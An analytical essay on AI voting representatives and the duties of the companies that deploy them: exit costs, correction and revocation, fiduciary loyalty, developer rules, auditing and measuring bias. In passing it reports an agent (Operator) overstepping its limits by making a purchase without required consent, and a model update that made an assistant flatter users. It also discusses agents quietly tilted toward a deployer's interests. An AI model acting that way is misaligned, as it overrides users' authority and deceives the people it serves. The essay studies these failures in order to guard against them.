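Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes that every citizen have an AI agent that votes on each bill as she would. Each citizen would decide how much freedom to give her agent and could take over on any question she cared about. Lavi compares the arrangement to hiring a lawyer, and a citizen could presumably replace an agent that served her badly, as she could a lawyer.

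The more trouble it is to leave, the less that threat protects her. Suppose, using the squared losses of the tax example, that a supplier would like to shift its agents' position two shillings above what their owners want, which gives each owner a loss of 4. A faithful rival exists, but moving to it is as much trouble to her as a loss of 1. She will put up with a shift of one shilling and leave if it is larger. A supplier that wants to keep her therefore halves its shift, and her loss falls from 4 to 1.

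If the rival also shifts its agents by one shilling, leaving no longer reduces her loss, so her own supplier can raise it to 2 before she goes. The rival can then raise its users' loss to 3, and her supplier can go to 4, as if nobody could leave. A newcomer could break this pattern with an agent that was better by more than the cost of moving, so suppliers have a reason to make moving expensive, for example by keeping the interviews from which an agent learned its owner's views. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, wants companies that change an assistant to let users keep their history with it, in portable form where possible. But he does not expect leaving to protect people much, because they cannot see how a company trained or monitors its assistant.

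An owner who ran an openly available model on her own computer would have more control, since no company could rewrite its instructions. She would still inherit the default views its developer had trained into it, and websites or institutions could still refuse to admit her agent. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, report that Amazon won a preliminary court order stopping the AI company Perplexity from sending shopping agents to its site. Amazon had accused Perplexity of passing the agents off as human customers, and a shop may have good reasons to refuse them. But if a town that ran a digital assembly admitted only agents from its approved supplier, residents would have no real choice of agent.

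Lavi recognises a larger version of this problem. Setting up her system requires a central organiser, who must then hand power to everyone else, and people who seek power rarely give it up. She calls this the most pressing worry about her proposal. Her only answer is a wager, on the grounds that nobody will ever use the system if nobody develops it.

Online organisations may be an easier place to start. In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed personal voting agents for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically vote with digital tokens on shared rules and spending. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, which proposes a rival design, reports that the agents would learn from each member's past actions and that Buterin hoped they would counter low turnout and the dominance of large token holders.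 A member who dislikes the results can usually sell her tokens and leave, which is much easier than moving out of a town.

Buterin also worried that social pressure makes members hide their real preferences. An agent that learned from votes cast under pressure would keep voting the same way after the pressure ended. If votes still counted in proportion to tokens, faithful agents would leave large holders with the same advantage.

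### Correcting the agent and taking back its authority

A user who can correct her agent needs no outside investigator, because she is the best authority on her own views. Habermolt recalculates a group's result as soon as a user edits her agent's opinion, but few users edited anything. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys now think that getting users to come back is at least as hard as representing them accurately. They think nobody checks an agent when the outcome will change nothing.

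Binding decisions might draw more attention, but in a large electorate one agent's mistake hardly ever changes the result, so each owner has little reason to look for it. The corrections owners do make would also remove little of the deployer's influence. If it biased 10,000 agents and a tenth of the owners noticed and corrected theirs, 9,000 would still vote its way. Low and Duys warn that an agent nobody revises comes to reflect the firm that built its underlying model.

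Owners may not recognise a mistake even when they look. In an example from Low and Duys, an agent interviews a parent about banning social media for under-15s. If it asks how worried she is about children's mental health online, she leans towards a ban. If it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online, she leans against. Either way, she could read the agent's opinion afterwards and sincerely agree that it was hers.

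Revoking an agent's authority hurts a deployer more than correcting the agent does, because the deployer loses a vote it could influence. If authority lapsed unless the owner renewed it each year, her inattention would hurt the deployer instead of helping it. But owners who forgot to renew would have no representative, which is the problem the agents were supposed to solve.

Revocation also works only if the owner learns what her agent did in time to undo it. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask permission before any significant or irreversible action, but Desai and Riedl recount that it spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs and their delivery for a *Washington Post* reporter without consulting him. He found out from his credit card company, which had no part in the agent's choice, and he could still have tried to cancel. Similarly, whoever counts the votes in a digital assembly could tell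 owners directly how their agents voted and wait a week before the result took effect.

### The duties of care and loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a company director, is someone the law requires to act for another person's benefit because he has power over her affairs. American company law imposes two main duties on directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and use competent judgment, and the duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's. A breach of care is usually a knowledge failure, while a breach of loyalty is an incentive failure.

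Courts enforce directors' duty of loyalty far more strictly than their duty of care. Under the business judgment rule, as the State of Delaware explains it, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care and in good faith, even if it turned out to be unwise. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* describes a New York court that cleared the board of American Express, although the directors had given up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money for no convincing reason. But directors who do business with their own company must, according to Open Casebook, either get honest approval from fully informed directors or shareholders with no stake in the deal, or show that the deal was entirely fair.

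Block, Maimone and Ross, three New York lawyers, explain that courts defer to decision-makers who have no personal financial interest in the decision. The tax model supports this policy. A sanction moves a self-interested guardian's decision towards what people want. A guardian with no conflict of interest already chooses his best estimate of what they want, so penalising his honest errors may only make him timid. A judge can also identify a conflict more easily than a bad forecast, because a director's stake in a contract leaves a record.

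The duty of care is also useful in the model, because a sanction gives even an honest guardian more reason to find things out. Lange, who wants the companies behind AI assistants to owe users fiduciary duties, treats this inquiry as central to that duty. He argues that a company that could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look for it is in breach, even if its decisions happen to be right. By that standard, a deployer that never checked whether its representatives misjudged poorer people would already have failed them.

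Proving a breach of the duty of loyalty does not require proof of harm either. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she profits from is in breach even if the investment succeeds. This rule would help people with digital representatives, who could rarely prove that a biased vote had harmed them. Desai and Riedl illustrate the problem with an agent told to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent buys one for $350 from a seller that pays its company a commission, although another seller has the identical model for $300. The buyer has overpaid by $50 but is probably pleased to be under budget.

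Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Desai and Riedl point out that none of these covers the company's conflict of interest with the buyer, and they would add loyalty to the list. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise treats a deployer's secret instructions as a possible breach of loyalty when they conflict with what the user asked for. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Selling someone an overpriced phonograph would hardly meet that threshold.

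Lange also shows how a failure of care can turn into a failure of loyalty. A company that trains on users' satisfaction relies on an imperfect measure of their interests, which at first is a question of competence. If it learns that the measure has failed and keeps it because a correction would reduce engagement, it becomes disloyal. A company that trains on whatever keeps users subscribed has a conflict of interest from the start. On this view, OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model flatter users, was a failure of care, and withdrawing it within days kept it from becoming a failure of loyalty.

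Fiduciary law requires a guardian with a conflict of interest to eliminate the conflict if he can. If he can't, he must neutralise it, which means preventing it from affecting his judgment. If that is also impossible, he must stop the activity. A fund company with pension contracts to protect could eliminate its conflict by letting an unconnected organisation run its investors' AI representatives. It could try to neutralise the conflict by separating the staff who train the representatives from the staff who sell pensions.

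Lange doubts that neutralising works well for commercial assistants, because companies train them on much the same engagement they profit from. Representatives are a somewhat easier case, because a deployer can train them to match choices people have already made.

Courts have been willing to hold companies responsible for what their software does. When an Air Canada chatbot gave a passenger bad advice, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. This also seems right in principle. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own, so a duty of loyalty would do more good if it bound the people who control them.

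*Disloyalty Without Limits*, a 2006 study of company law, shows how a strict duty can weaken. It describes how Delaware courts, which used to ask whether a conflicted deal was fair, stopped examining the terms once a "neutral" body had approved them. Similarly, a deployer could appoint a panel of respected residents to approve its instructions, and the panel might know very little about what it was approving.

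Somebody also has to sue, and one tilted vote harms each person so little that few would. Critics raised this problem of scale against an earlier proposal to make online platforms "information fiduciaries", and warned that the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange answers them partly by narrowing his proposal to long-running AI assistants and partly by relying on changes inside companies, such as audit trails, instead of individual lawsuits. This makes the duty more practical but leaves the people represented with no penalty they can impose themselves.

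A deployer that represents a whole town also owes loyalty to people who want opposite things. A lawyer could not act for both sides of a lawsuit. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. Requiring the deployer to represent everyone accurately and favour nobody is the obvious solution, but a deployer that had deliberately skewed the result could then call that an error, and courts are lenient about errors.

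### Rules that developers set for deployers

Many deployers will build representatives on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which can restrict the instructions deployers give the model and cut off those who break its rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The February 2025 version, which Desai and Riedl examine, set out a chain of command that put the platform's instructions first, then those of developers (businesses that build products on the model), then those of users. In one example, a shop has told its assistant to steer customers towards the shop's own goods, and a customer asks to buy a competitor's product. OpenAI approved of an assistant that declined and offered something similar from the shop.

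A customer knows that a shop's assistant works for the shop, and Desai and Riedl note that the law would treat the assistant as the shop's agent, not the customer's. A voting representative under the same chain of command would likewise be the deployer's agent, even though it voted in somebody else's name.

Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, gives users more protection in principle. Deployers may restrict or adjust what Claude does for users, but they may not turn it against users' basic interests. A model that reliably followed this rule could refuse a crude instruction to vote for the deployer's plan. It would have more trouble with an instruction to assume that people prefer lower spending when their files are unclear, because that assumption could be an honest guess.

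These rules also govern only what a deployer tells the model. A deployer could leave plan B off the list, or choose the counting rule after seeing the predictions, without giving the model any improper instruction. Developers have little reason to look for such conduct among their paying customers, and a deployer they expelled could switch to an open model, which anyone can run without supervision.

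The developer may also have a stake in the decision. If a town's representatives were voting on whether to let the developer build a data centre nearby, residents would rely on the developer to enforce rules against itself, and it could rewrite those rules at any time.

### Who audits, and who audits the auditor

Outside auditors could catch some of what developers miss. Desai and Riedl think that avoiding conflicts of interest in purchases may be a requirement precise enough for companies to design for and then prove they have met. In the phonograph example, an auditor could offer the agent two identical phonographs many times, switch which seller pays the commission, and check whether the agent favors the seller who pays. An auditor could similarly compare a representative's votes with and without the deployer's instructions. Desai and Riedl suggest that legislators could protect companies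 from some liability if the companies pass rigorous tests.

Much of the current regulation of advanced AI has a different purpose. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company could comply while its voting agents favoured its own plan for a piece of land. Tests for dangerous capabilities would not reveal this bias either, since an agent needs no unusual ability to be biased.

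The people who commission an audit also decide what it looks for. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages at which those affected by an AI system could have a say, including whether to build it, what data to collect, how to label that data and what to reward in training. At present a few people usually make these choices. Bachmann and colleagues treat each stage as a kind of election, and hope that this framework will lead to measures auditors can use. They don't propose particular institutions, but they recognise that somebody must decide how much weight each group's preferences get, and want that decision to be democratic too.

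An auditor also guards other people's interests, so it too can fail through lack of knowledge or bad incentives. Lange wants reviewers who have no commercial tie to the company, can see its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, and may publish what they find. These conditions reduce both risks. An auditor paid by the company could lose next year's contract if it reports a tilt, and even an honest auditor can miss the tilt if it sees only what the company shows it.

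Checking the auditors would help. Suppose an auditor gains 5 by overlooking a tilt, and a second auditor rechecks one audit in ten and always finds what the first one hid. Hiding the tilt is then no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 50. But somebody has to collect the penalty and choose the second auditor, and if the deployer is a government, that may be the same government. Adding more auditors can make a cover-up harder to organise, but somebody still needs the power to dismiss the last one. Residents could hold that power if they elected the auditor or chose a panel by lot to appoint it, and funded it from a levy that the deployer could not cut.

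### Measuring betrayal

A preference model that people control themselves could supply evidence that every other method needs, an estimate of what a faithful guardian would have done. Mill complained that Parliament misjudged working men but could not show by how much. If, before a council decided, each resident's own agent recorded what that resident would want, the residents could compare the decision with their combined wishes and publish the difference without revealing anyone's answers.

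In the tax model, the ignorant guardian with a serious conflict of interest and no sanction sets taxes two shillings too high on average, with an error variance of 4. Suppose the agents' combined estimate also has an error variance of 4. The residents would learn little from a single decision, since the tax would come out lower than the agents' estimate about one time in four. Over 25 decisions, the average gap would be about 2 shillings, give or take 0.6, which a faithful guardian would almost never produce by chance. The residents could show this to a court, a newspaper or the guardian himself, and an honest guardian would also learn from it.

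The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are random, but preference models tend to be biased towards a default. If the agents guess 1.5 shillings too low on everything, a faithful guardian will seem to overcharge by 1.5, and collecting more decisions will not help. The residents can correct for this by comparing decisions in which the guardian has a stake with those in which he has none. A faithful guardian would show a gap of 1.5 in both groups, while the self-serving one would show 1.5 where he has nothing to gain and 3.5 where he does. The difference of 2 is due to his interests. This works only if the agents are equally biased on both sets of questions, which the residents would have to test by asking a sample of people directly.

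It also fails if the agents' supplier gains from the same decisions as the guardian. If the supplier raises its agents' estimates by two shillings on just those decisions, the gap there falls from 3.5 back to 1.5 and the record no longer shows the betrayal. So if a council and its residents used the same company's model, even perfect agreement between them would not rule out a betrayal. Suppliers with opposed interests, such as a tenants' union and a landlords' association, would be better placed to expose each other's bias, although two agents built on the same underlying model may share a bias that neither supplier introduced.

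Measuring the gap does not punish the guardian for it. An exact figure for how far the Stamp Act departed from the colonists' wishes would not have unseated any member of Parliament, because the colonists could not vote for Parliament, and English voters hoping for lower taxes might have welcomed it. The measurement is much more useful to people who already have a vote. Fearon objected to elections as punishment partly because voters see little of what politicians do, and a record of gaps would let them distinguish an unlucky representative from a disloyal one.

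### Keeping a binding vote

The people represented could make the decisions themselves and use the model only for advice. BeTrueCore, a response to Buterin, proposes a design in which people vote, AI systems can read but not act, and the results stay hidden until everyone has finished, so that nobody follows the crowd. The design has not been built, and the paper mixes it with speculation about random-number generators detecting a collective mind. It would also weight each vote by the quality of the voter's past "ethical judgments", so whoever designed the test of quality would decide whose votes counted most.

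Even when all votes count equally, an adviser can change the result. Suppose that 520 of a town's 1,000 voters oppose a plan and 480 support it, and that 700 of them follow whatever their agent recommends. If a biased instruction makes the agents wrongly recommend the plan to 35 of the opponents who follow advice, the plan passes by 515 to 485. A voter who suspects the bias can ignore her agent's advice, but she then loses any useful information it could have given her about the plan. She would do better to consult a second agent from another supplier, and to see the arguments as well as the recommendation.

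Nobody has time to vote on everything, so a town could let agents handle routine decisions but have residents themselves vote on any decision that enough of them challenged. Every few years, it could also ask everyone whether to keep the deployer and its auditor. A deployer that tilted results would risk having them overturned and losing its contract. Residents would only need to notice that something was wrong, and their own agents' records could help them do so. Low and Duys accept that knowing what someone would prefer is a long way from having a mandate to act for her, and a periodic vote would supply at least part of that mandate.

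A vote on the deployer could still go against a minority. If the agents served most residents well but were consistently wrong about what the rest wanted, the majority would have good reason to renew the contract. People who cannot vote, such as seventeen-year-olds or foreign residents, would be in a weaker position still. Even with agents as accurate as anyone's and a complete record of how the council had ignored them, they would have to persuade other people to vote on the basis of that record.
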